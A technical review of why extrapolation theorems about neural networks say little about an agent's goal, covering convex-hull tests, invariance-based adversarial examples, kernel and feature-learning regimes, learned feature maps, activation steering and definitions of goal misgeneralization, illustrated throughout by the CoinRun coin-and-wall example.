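The ceiling that Ziomek and colleagues derive for networks with layer normalization holds for every input, so it applies to images. It adds less there, because pixel values lie in a closed and bounded range and any continuous function on such a range has a maximum. Even a network without layer normalization therefore has a finite ceiling on images.

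Kang and colleagues observed predictions drifting towards a constant on ordinary bounded images, so their finding applies to semantic shift better than the other extrapolation results do. However, they did not measure unfamiliarity by raw distance.

### The dispute over "outside the data"

One could ask whether the moved coin lies inside or outside the training data without considering rays to infinity, but researchers disagree about how to draw that line. Balestriero and colleagues use the convex hull, and their theory starts from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As Balestriero and colleagues quote it, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

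The claim about large N cannot be right for a new point. To see why, suppose the ball has radius 1 and the new point y lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N.

1. Then y is a weighted average of the xᵢ, so y·y is the same weighted average of the products y·xᵢ. At least one of these products must be as large as y·y.
2. For that i, rearranging gives ‖y − xᵢ/2‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ‖/2 ≤ 1/2. So y lies in a ball of radius at most 1/2 around xᵢ/2.
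3. Each such ball has at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the original volume, and there are N of them.

The probability is therefore at most N/2^d, which is still close to 0 when N is just above the quoted threshold. The threshold probably belongs to a related question, whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the rest. Each of the N points could do so, which raises the bound to N²/2^d, and this stops being small around N = 2^(d/2). The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, because in 100 dimensions a new point has a fair chance of landing in the hull only with about 10³⁰ training points or more.

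Real images aren't uniformly distributed in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also ran experiments. When they kept only some of the pixels of each image, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels kept. They also created data along a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, and the share again fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. The share depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, however simple the data may be within it.

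They then ran the same test on representations with 512 numbers. One came from a random linear projection of the image, and the others from the image network ResNet-18, either untrained or pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull when they used 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen numbers from the 512.

| Dataset | Random projection (10 / 20 / 30) | Untrained ResNet-18 (10 / 20 / 30) | Pretrained ResNet-18 (10 / 20 / 30) |
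|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83 / 12 / 0 | 94 / 21 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR (small photos) | 89 / 41 / 15 | 88 / 23 / 0 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet (large photos) | 81 / 48 / 22 | 91 / 30 / 3 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

Adding dimensions can push a point out of the hull but never back in, so the shares inside the hull can't be higher with all 512 dimensions. Training didn't reliably increase these shares. With 30 dimensions, 22% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull for the random projection and 1% for the pretrained network.

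Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that these are the wrong coordinates. For example, two neurons may respond most strongly to different positions on a line. As a stimulus moves from one position to the other, the pair of activations traces a curve that lies off the straight segment between its ends. If the training examples are at the two ends, every stimulus between them is outside the convex hull of their activations, even though it is between them on the line.

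Bonnasse-Gahot sought to recover the underlying coordinates by compressing the 128 activations of the last hidden layer in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The compression used an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The reconstructed activations then went back into the original network, whose weights stayed fixed. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the training hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, which allowed a comparison of images inside and outside. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor of correct classification than hull membership.

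The measurements are compatible, since the table also shows most test images inside the hull when only ten numbers are considered. The disagreement is over which space to look at, and Bonnasse-Gahot has the better argument, because distance in the compressed space predicts errors. However, the networks were small, and the compressed space only has to preserve the information used to assign class labels.

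Neither test measures meaning. Averaging two screens pixel by pixel gives a double exposure with half-transparent coins in two places. This image lies inside the pixel hull even though it shows no level that the game can produce, while an ordinary new level lies outside. In the compressed space, if an agent trained with coins at the far left and the far right, a coin in the middle would have an average position and might well fall inside the hull, even if the agent had never had to fetch a coin from there. If the training labels never depended on the coin's position, the compressed space may have no coordinate for it.

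### Guarantees that hold while the meaning changes

Robustness research provides the clearest evidence that guarantees stated in raw coordinates can conflict with what an input means. It mostly concerns small changes to an input rather than distant inputs, but the conditions of its guarantees are also stated in terms of pixel values.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an input a semantic perturbation if it alters the input's true class, as judged by an oracle such as a human, and a nuisance perturbation if it doesn't. Most work on adversarial examples looks for nuisance perturbations that change a network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues looked instead for semantic perturbations that leave the answer unchanged.

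"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes an invertible classifier, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the prediction. Combining the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and running the network backwards produces a new image. These new images looked like the second image but produced exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The classifier was competitive for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18. A search by gradient descent found the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that isn't invertible.

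A network inevitably loses some information when it reduces an image to 1,000 scores, but surprisingly, the lost information includes nearly everything a person would use to name the object. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use all the evidence for a class if part of it is enough to predict the label. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could predict where the reward would be from the right-hand wall alone.

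Excessive invariance can also extend along straight lines. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one image and moved step by step towards another, each time removing the part of the step that would have changed the network's confidence. In one example, they began with a goose and ended with what any person would call a Scottish terrier, which a ResNet-50 still classified as a goose with very high confidence. Confidence stayed high along the straight line between the two images. The output along this line would be constant, so even a complete description of it would not show where the image changed from a goose to a dog.

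A formal guarantee can make matters worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a mathematical certificate that, for at least 87% of test images, its label was correct and would stay the same under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4. The certificate relies on the assumption that such alterations never turn one digit into another.

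Small changes to an image's pixels can change which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that moved each digit towards the most similar training image of a different digit, within the classifier's certified limit of 0.4. One of the team also altered images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones. The certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automatic alterations. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the manual ones, almost exactly the same as a classifier that never changed its label. Where the proof held, the classifier kept the original label even when people saw a different digit, so its answer was wrong.

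Classifiers trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often on such images, and all the robust models did worse than an undefended network. Randomly shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 2023 paper *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reports that no method available at the time reduced such errors while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

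Choosing a better limit doesn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch next to two altered versions at the same Euclidean distance from it. One has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has faint random noise. A limit large enough to allow the noise also allows the pineapple. They point out that this must happen in any dataset with small objects, because hiding a small object takes only a small change. The same reasoning applies to small objects in a video game, such as a coin.

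Tramèr and colleagues show how hard it is to replace pixel distance with a distance that follows meaning. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest example. Similarly, a distance that always placed situations calling for the same action closer together than situations calling for different ones would already give us a perfect policy for an agent. We couldn't use it to restate a theorem about the agent without first knowing what the agent ought to do everywhere.

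The lemma only rules out an easy route to perfect alignment, and a rougher measure may still be useful. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest pixel change of 240/255. Noise, blur and a change in colour saturation leave it a rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns it into something else. Their measure is based on the directions from an image towards training images of other classes. It rates an alteration by how far it goes in any of these directions, relative to the distance at which the class changes. On ImageNet, it separated alterations that preserve the class from those that don't about as well as DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements of similarity.

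This is real progress for classifiers, but training the measure to capture a change in meaning takes labelled examples from both sides of the change. The coin is always at the wall in the CoinRun training levels, so a measure trained on them couldn't capture what changes when the coin is moved.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found these conflicts on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, so they are not limited to MNIST, where the permitted changes are large. The team's best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 examined these and could not reliably find the labelled object in 727. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The team estimates that people would classify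 about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, close to the ceiling it predicts for networks with unlimited computing power. The study used only three human raters, all from the team, and the attack targeted an unusually robust network. Still, the results make it hard to argue that keeping pixel changes small guarantees that an image keeps its meaning.

### Where raw inputs matter in practice

Input-space results can still be useful. Many deployment shifts change only the numbers that represent a situation, not the situation itself, and these shifts can be dangerous.

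The theorems about distant inputs are most useful for faulty sensors. A robot's force sensor might read between −5 and 5 during training, then jump to 10,000 when a wire comes loose. Unlike a pixel value, this reading can move far along a ray in input space. If the network's output continues with a slope of 0.3 in that direction, the fault adds about 3,000 to a motor command. A guarantee that the output levels off would be worth having, even though we would learn nothing from it about the robot's goal. Engineers can also cut off readings outside the expected range, which takes less work, but they have to anticipate the fault.

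A network can fail on images with unfamiliar brightness even when every pixel value is within the normal range. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) tested networks on negatives, in which each pixel value x becomes 1 − x. On colour images of German traffic signs, a network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. Ten people who did the same task scored 98.5% on the normal images and 97.3% on the negatives. On CIFAR-10, where objects of one class come in many colours, the deepest network's accuracy fell less, from 84% to 48%. Misreading traffic signs this often would be a serious problem in a self-driving car, whatever its goal.

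More recent evidence comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for policies that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. As *DIVA* (2026) describes it, the policies train only on standard demonstrations and are then tested on 10,030 variants of the tasks. Some variants change the light or degrade the image. Others move the camera, or add distracting objects and displace the target. One early policy, OpenVLA, handled a change in lighting worse than a change in the situation. It succeeded in 8% of the tasks with changed lighting and 15% of those with sensor noise, but in 28.5% of those with changed object layouts.

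Newer policies have mostly overcome this weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a policy that lost at most 1.6 percentage points to changes in lighting, background or sensor noise, but 78.8 points when the camera moved. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks, 86.8% with changed lighting, 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with changed layouts. Moving the camera changes most of the pixels but leaves the objects in place, while moving an object changes few pixels but also changes what the arm should do. The *ΔWAM* policy had similar success rates in both cases, so neither pixel distance nor change in meaning alone would have predicted them.

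These results show that changes in raw inputs matter, but they don't test the theorems. The pixel values stay within their range, and we can't tell from a success rate whether the network's outputs grew, levelled off or returned to a constant.

### Novelty on one critical dimension

An input can resemble the training data in almost every respect but differ in the one that determines the right answer, or it can differ in many respects that don't affect the answer. How much an input differs in the respect that determines the answer may therefore predict behaviour better than its overall distance from the training data.

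Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) provide good evidence for this in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They used images generated from known factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, and trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods to recover those factors from the image. In one experiment, they withheld the upper range of a single factor from training. For example, a model might be trained only on small and medium-sized hearts, then tested on a large heart in a familiar position.

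The models got the size badly wrong and the position mostly right. Their estimates of the withheld factor tended towards its training average, similar to the drift Kang and colleagues observed. Their estimates of the other factors varied more than on ordinary test images but were nearly as accurate. Both answers came from the same image, which has only one distance from the training data under any given measure, so we could not have used that distance to decide which answer to trust.

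Models sometimes handle a new value better when it lies in a gap within the training range rather than beyond it, but having training data on both sides isn't enough in general. When Schott and colleagues withheld intermediate values, models did almost as well as on ordinary test images in one dataset of simple 3D scenes, but clearly worse in two others.

Whether an input counts as new also depends on what varied in training. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a convolutional network that was trained on normal images of every class and negatives of nine classes, and then recognized 97.7% of the negatives of the remaining class. This training did not change the pixel distance between an image and its negative, but it made inversion a familiar variation. A plain multilayer network trained on the same data scored 0%, so the architecture matters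 as well.

This approach is difficult because the critical dimension has to be found in advance. Schott and colleagues knew the factors because they had generated the images from them. For a deployed agent, someone has to work out which features of a situation affect what the right action is, and an aligned distance would require much the same knowledge. In CoinRun, the critical dimension is the coin's distance from the wall, which never varied in training. The designers could have measured it in every level, but they would first have had to suspect that the agent might not be looking for the coin.

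## Applying the theorems to a learned representation

A critic of the kernel theorems can object that pixel distance is the wrong measure. A trained network turns a screen into a representation φ(x) and computes its action from that, so the relevant distance is between φ(x) and the representations of the training screens. Moving the coin changes about 1% of the pixel values, but it could change φ(x) a great deal or not at all. The theorems of Xu and colleagues and of Ziomek and colleagues cannot capture this difference, because training in the kernel regime does not change φ. A defender might accept the objection and propose treating φ(x) as the input and applying the theorems to the readout h.

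### Why features stay fixed in the kernel limit

A very wide network can fit its data while hardly changing any single unit. Take a network with n hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σᵢ vᵢ·relu(uᵢ·x),

whose weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at random values of order 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the output from growing with the width. It also appears in the gradient, so training moves each uᵢ, and with it the unit's activation, by an amount of order 1/√n. The last layer multiplies that change by vᵢ/√n, so each unit's effect on the output is of order 1/n. All these effects follow the same gradient and push the output the same way, so together they change it by an amount of order 1. With 10,000 units, each activation moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001, yet the output moves by about 1. As n grows, the change in any one unit goes to zero.

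Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove a general version. They consider a family of ways to scale the starting weights and the learning rate with the width. If a scaling in this family gives a stable infinite-width limit in which the network learns anything, then either the activations of the last hidden layer change during training or the network follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The default scaling in the software library PyTorch gives a kernel limit. Ordinary PyTorch networks can still learn features, because they are finite and the theorem concerns infinite width. Yang and Hu also describe a scaling whose infinite-width limit does learn features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the kernel case the lazy regime and the feature-learning case the rich regime.

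Yang and Hu compared the two limits on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random after training in the kernel limit, but formed separate groups for cities and states in the feature-learning limit. The feature-learning limit also did better on word analogies. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel's accuracy on them is very close to zero.

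Some writers on AI alignment conclude that kernel theory leaves out much of what makes deep learning work. If the units don't change, a unit that detects cars has to exist in the random starting weights, which is very unlikely for anything so complex. They also point to transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another with less data. Suppose a network in the kernel regime has learned the function f₁ from the first task. Training on the second task's inputs X and targets Y then gives

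f₂(x*) = f₁(x*) + Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₁(X)).

Training on the first task leaves the kernel Θ unchanged, so only the starting point f₁ carries over to the second. Suppose both tasks depend on whether a picture contains eyes, but eyes raise the score in the first task and lower it in the second. Then f₁ scores eyes the wrong way for the second task, whereas a network that had learned an eye detector could use it in both.

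The same limitation applies to an agent, because in the kernel regime the similarity between two screens does not depend on what the designers reward. The theorems therefore do not describe how a network might come to represent the coin more strongly than the wall, or the reverse.

### How much the fixed features cost

The argument is right about the limit, but several results suggest it overstates how much this matters. An infinitely wide network may not need to learn a car detector, because its infinitely many random units already include one. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) proves a version of this. If the random features cover every possible setting of the earlier layers' weights, reweighting them in the last layer can reproduce any change that training would have made to the features.

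Sernau also trained a six-layer transformer on web text with four versions of its feedforward blocks: an ordinary version, one with a frozen first layer, a standard kernel version, and a kernel version that imitates Adam, an optimizer that uses momentum and adapts its step sizes. The standard kernel version did worse than the frozen-layer version. Neither can learn features, so feature learning cannot explain the difference. Sernau attributes it to the plain gradient descent that standard kernel theory assumes. The Adam-like kernel version closely matched the frozen-layer version at many widths.

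This is good evidence that the optimizer accounts for part of the gap. However, the experiment matched the kernel to a network with frozen features, and Sernau leaves to future work whether it would catch up with the unfrozen network at infinite width. The theorem also doesn't help much with extrapolation. It shows that the last layer could select a useful feature, but many weightings fit the same training data, and they can disagree on every other input.

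The benefit of learning features varies with the task. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their own kernels. On staircase functions, whose terms bring in new input variables step by step, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller with more than about 1,000 examples. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples. When the labels were shuffled, leaving nothing that could generalize, standard measures of how much the features had changed often came out about the same as for the true labels. So a large change in φ doesn't show that φ has become more useful.

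Changing features during training can even reduce accuracy. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard labelled CIFAR-10 images with functions that suited the kernel to different degrees. The same functions were hard for both networks and kernels to learn, but the kernels were more accurate. The researchers attributed the networks' overfitting mostly to the change in their kernels during training. They also cite earlier findings that networks' usual advantage over kernels shrinks greatly when the kernel is taken from later in training. Kernel theory may therefore describe a network fairly well once its features are in place, which makes the proposed repair worth trying.

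### Moving the theorems to the readout

The theorems apply best when the learned representation φ is fixed. Suppose engineers freeze a pretrained network and train a new two-layer readout h that takes φ(x) as its input. If h meets the other assumptions, its output becomes linear along rays in φ-space, just as Xu and colleagues proved for raw inputs. Fewer of the results apply if the engineers train φ and h together. The result of Hein and colleagues still holds for a ReLU readout because it depends only on the architecture, but the kernel results assume that the readout's training inputs stay fixed.

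*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on φ. In its Definition 1, two laws that might have generated the training data, P₁ and P₂, are observationally equivalent to within ε if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε.

Proposition 1 limits how well anyone can tell such laws apart. Suppose one of them generates n examples with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and we use some method to guess which. For the law that our method identifies less reliably, the chance of guessing right is at most

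Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, treat the n target values as a single point in n-dimensional space. The two laws predict points about √n·ε apart, and the noise scatters the data around the true one. The best guess is whichever point is nearer, and it is right as long as the noise along the line between them is less than half the distance.

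With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 52% for 100 examples, 69% for 10,000, and so close to 100% for a million that it no longer matters. More data therefore helps if the laws differ at all within the training range. In CoinRun, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the wall can choose the same move on every training screen. If they do, ε = 0 and the limit is Φ(0) = 50% however many levels we collect. Testing the agent on held-out levels of the same kind doesn't help either.

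In the main experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. A network that received x had a training error of 0.3% and a test error of 155.9%. An identical network that received φ(x) = (sin x, cos x) had an error of 0.3% in both training and testing. The map φ wraps the number line around a circle, so every test input lands on a point that training covered.

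The features determined how the network extrapolated, because the training data barely distinguished the sine from its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two functions differ by at most about 1% on the training range, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the polynomial had been the true law, the network with the periodic features would have had a test error of 99.8%. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 sets no limit here, because the data contain no noise and the two functions do differ slightly. One of the network's two features is the target itself, so the researchers had in effect supplied the answer.

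Correct features are not always enough. The table gives test errors for the sine and for two other tasks. One is predicting the speed of a simulated chemical reaction from the amounts of two substances, where the correct features include the product of the two amounts. The other is predicting how long real planets take to orbit their stars, where the correct features are the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass.

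| Task | Neural network on raw inputs | Neural network on correct features | Linear regression on correct features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Chemical reaction | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Planetary orbits | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

The network did well only on the sine, where the features mapped the test inputs back into the training range. In the other two tasks, φ(x) still lay outside that range, and the network had to extrapolate in φ-space much as it had in the raw inputs. Linear regression succeeded because the target is linear in those features.

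### What the repair needs from the feature map

Applying the theorems also requires finding φ. Aguilar and colleagues gave sequence models a task whose answer depended only on position in a repeating cycle. The models' error beyond the training range was at most about 0.2% when they were given features of exactly the right period. It was between roughly 5.5% and 99% with every other encoding of position, even when the models could have learned the right period by adjusting their weights.

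Training error does not reliably identify the right map. In another experiment, a map with a frequency 10% too low had a lower average training error than the exact map (0.004 versus 0.008) but a much higher test error (0.258 versus 0.008). A partly correct map can also be worse than no map. On a target that combined four coordinates, applying the correct map to only some of them gave test errors between 0.503 and 0.599, while using the raw inputs gave 0.353.

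A little data from just outside the training range is more useful. In 300 trials with the sine, Aguilar and colleagues chose between four feature maps by their error on held-out data. They chose the periodic map in 81% of trials when that data came from inside the training range, and in every trial when it came from a narrow strip beyond the edge. The CoinRun equivalent would be a few levels with the coin some steps away from the wall. But as with the distance measures for images, the designers have to know in which direction to extend the data.

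The map φ must also keep the information that the right action depends on. Every useful φ discards some information. The periodic map discards which cycle x is in, which is harmless because the sine is the same in every cycle. But suppose the CoinRun agent's φ contains the obstacles and the distance to the right-hand wall, but not the position of the coin. Every test level then falls inside the training support in φ-space. A theorem about the readout could correctly guarantee that the agent will act as it did in training, even though this would make it run past the coin.

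Such a map is most helpful when deployment changes only how the inputs look. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognize tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. The chance that it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was 99.8% for familiar hospitals and 75.4% for a new hospital that stained its samples differently. Converting every image to a common staining raised the figure for the new hospital to 98.4%. In this case, the researchers knew that staining colour was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

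For a learned φ, we usually don't know how it maps new situations. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines a network that was not trained on the digits 5 to 9, and describes the gradient features of those digits as entangled, with no separate cluster for any of the five. Kang and colleagues found that features can also shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

We can compute φ(x) for any screen we have, but a guarantee about other screens would require knowing how φ behaves on all of them. φ is itself a trained network that takes pixels as input, and its behaviour outside the training data is what the input-space theorems were meant to describe. Applying the theorems to h therefore moves the original problem to φ without solving it.

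### The coin, the wall and the scale of the features

Suppose that φ is known and keeps the coin and the wall as two separate features, so that φ(x) = (1, 1) when both are present. The two always occur together in training, and the target value is 1. A linear readout with weights w₁ and w₂ fits the data whenever

w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training input (1, 1) to the weights. It therefore ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The readout then assigns a value of 0.5 to either the coin or the wall alone.

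Now suppose the wall feature is three times larger, so the training input is (1, 3). The condition becomes w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and the smallest solution is w = (0.1, 0.3). The coin alone, (1, 0), gets 0.1, and the wall alone, (0, 3), gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Kernel regression gives the same result. The training input's similarity to itself is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and its similarity to the coin alone is 1, so the prediction for the coin is 1/10.

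Both readouts output exactly 1 on every training input. If the agent heads for whatever has the highest readout value, it is indifferent between the coin and the wall under the first readout and goes to the wall under the second, so the scale of the representation determines the goal. In general, if the coin feature has size a and the wall feature size b, the coin's share of the value is a²/(a² + b²). Rescaling the features to equal size would restore the tie, but the designers want values of 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall. A single training example with the wall alone and a target of 0 would produce these values, because it forces w₂ to be 0 and w₁ to be 1.

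Feature learning may make the outcome more extreme. Yang and Hu mention a toy model in which the kernel regime favours a small sum of squared weights and the feature-learning regime favours a small sum of absolute weights. Minimising the sum of absolute weights puts all the weight on the larger feature, so the wall would get 1 and the coin 0 even if the wall feature were only 1% larger. With the same 1% difference, minimising the sum of squares would give the wall 0.505 and the coin 0.495.

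The training inputs in the coin and wall example don't meet the coverage condition in Xu and colleagues' theorem on linear targets. They all lie along the direction (1, 3), so they don't cover (1, 0), the direction of the coin alone.

The camels are an easier case if some of the photographs show empty deserts. A linear readout can then learn from the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1) to give the desert feature zero weight. Xu and colleagues note that data of full rank, meaning as many independent directions as there are features, identify a linear function uniquely, but that full rank isn't enough for a ReLU network. A ReLU readout could therefore still misclassify a camel on grass. The coin and the wall provide only one independent direction, so even a linear readout can't distinguish them.

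### Moving along directions inside a network

The example assumes that each feature has its own direction in φ-space. If this is true of real networks, a theorem about rays in φ-space might describe what happens as a feature grows stronger. Researchers can test the assumption by steering, which means changing a network's activations partway through its computation and observing the output. Steering tests h while bypassing φ.

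Steering along straight lines often works. The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* collects examples, such as image generators in which moving along one direction adds sunglasses or long hair to a face. The essay estimates that networks are perhaps 90% linear in their features, but calls this number uncalibrated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as directions.

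Braun also examined why steering fails, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering succeeds on average for many behaviours but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some individual questions, and that it often fails when the prompts change. Braun found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Where these conditions fail, a straight line is probably a poor model of how the network represents the behaviour.

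Some concepts lie on curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in the order of the week. If these seven points were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, far from the point for any day.

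The researchers moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along a straight line or along a curve fitted to the loop. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. In total, the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering by 0.93 along the line and 0.34 along the curve. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, this deviation was on average 2.8 times as large for straight lines as for curves.

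Wurgaft and colleagues found the same in a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports that straight paths between two positions crossed "voids" where the predicted image became garbled, and that some paths made the car jump to another place. The network also gave neighbouring activations to the car at the far left of the valley and the car at the goal on the right. So two situations can be close in φ-space but far apart in reality, as they can with pixel distance.

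Two other papers report similar problems with steering. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in simulations with surfaces of adjustable curvature, straight-line steering failed once the surface was curved enough, and stronger steering made the failure worse. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering halfway between representations of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700. The output reached the intended mean of 500, but its spread was too large.

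Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* concludes that straight-line steering succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line. If the concept lies on a curve, a ray in φ-space can leave the set of activations that real inputs produce, just as a ray in pixel space leaves the range of possible images. A theorem might correctly describe the readout beyond that set, even though no screen produces those activations. To predict what happens when the coin moves, we would need the curve that φ(x) follows as the coin gets farther from the wall. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit their loop because they had examples of all seven days, but the CoinRun training levels provide only one point on the coin's curve.

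### Whether only exact representations extrapolate

If approximate representations are this fragile, perhaps only an exact one can extrapolate, as Rocha and colleagues argued in September 2026. By their criterion, a system generalizes to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The two are structurally equivalent if their parts and operations correspond in a way that preserves every relation on all admissible inputs. For example, a program that multiplies a number by itself is equivalent to squaring, but a ReLU network fitted to samples of x² is not, however small its error on those samples.

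The best evidence offered for the criterion is that it matches the known successes and failures of ReLU networks, which can represent |x| exactly but not x². Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must determine which representable function is correct, a condition they call observability. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it won't produce the other forty-seven.

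The criterion is close to true by definition as a requirement for being exactly right everywhere, but it is too strong as a requirement for generalizing well enough to be useful. In the sine experiment of Aguilar and colleagues, the readout was an ordinary fitted network, yet its error on the new range was only 0.3%, because the periodic features kept its inputs where it was accurate. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the feature map was exact, but they also hold that a result inherits the limits of every fitted component used to produce it, and the readout's limits did little harm here. For a counterexample, they require a continuous system to agree exactly with the true mechanism under a shift chosen by an adversary, so high accuracy on a particular shift wouldn't count.

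The argument is stronger for long chains of computation. If each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and every later stage doubles it, the total error can reach about 105, while exact stages add none. An agent's run through a level is also a long chain, but an agent that looks at the screen before every move can correct some of its errors.

An agent could learn a rule exactly and still not have the intended goal. In CoinRun, an agent that had learned either "go to the coin" or "go to the right-hand end" exactly would apply it without error in every new level. Both rules fit all the training levels, so CoinRun fails the observability condition.

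An exact system could at least detect when the training data leaves the answer open. If it keeps every rule in its class that fits the data, it can check whether those rules agree on a new input. In one test by Rocha and colleagues, an exact model identified the 56.3% of distant questions whose answers the training data determined, while ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions. A CoinRun agent with both the coin rule and the wall rule among its candidates could find that they disagree once the coin is away from the wall, and flag the disagreement so its designers could specify which rule they meant. A readout that assigns a value of 0.9 to the wall and 0.1 to the coin would not show that the training data had left the choice open.

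## From a network's outputs to an agent's goal

Even if a theorem let us predict an agent's exact action on a new screen, we would learn little about its goal, because different goals can lead to the same action. Two formal definitions of goal misgeneralization rely on a goal inferred from behaviour across many situations.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and compare two explanations of it. In one, the policy is an "agent" that acts to collect reward under some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule d that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. Every R and every d gets a prior probability η, and the probability of the trajectory under each explanation is a weighted average:

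p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R)·η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d)·η_dev(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R)·η_agt(R).

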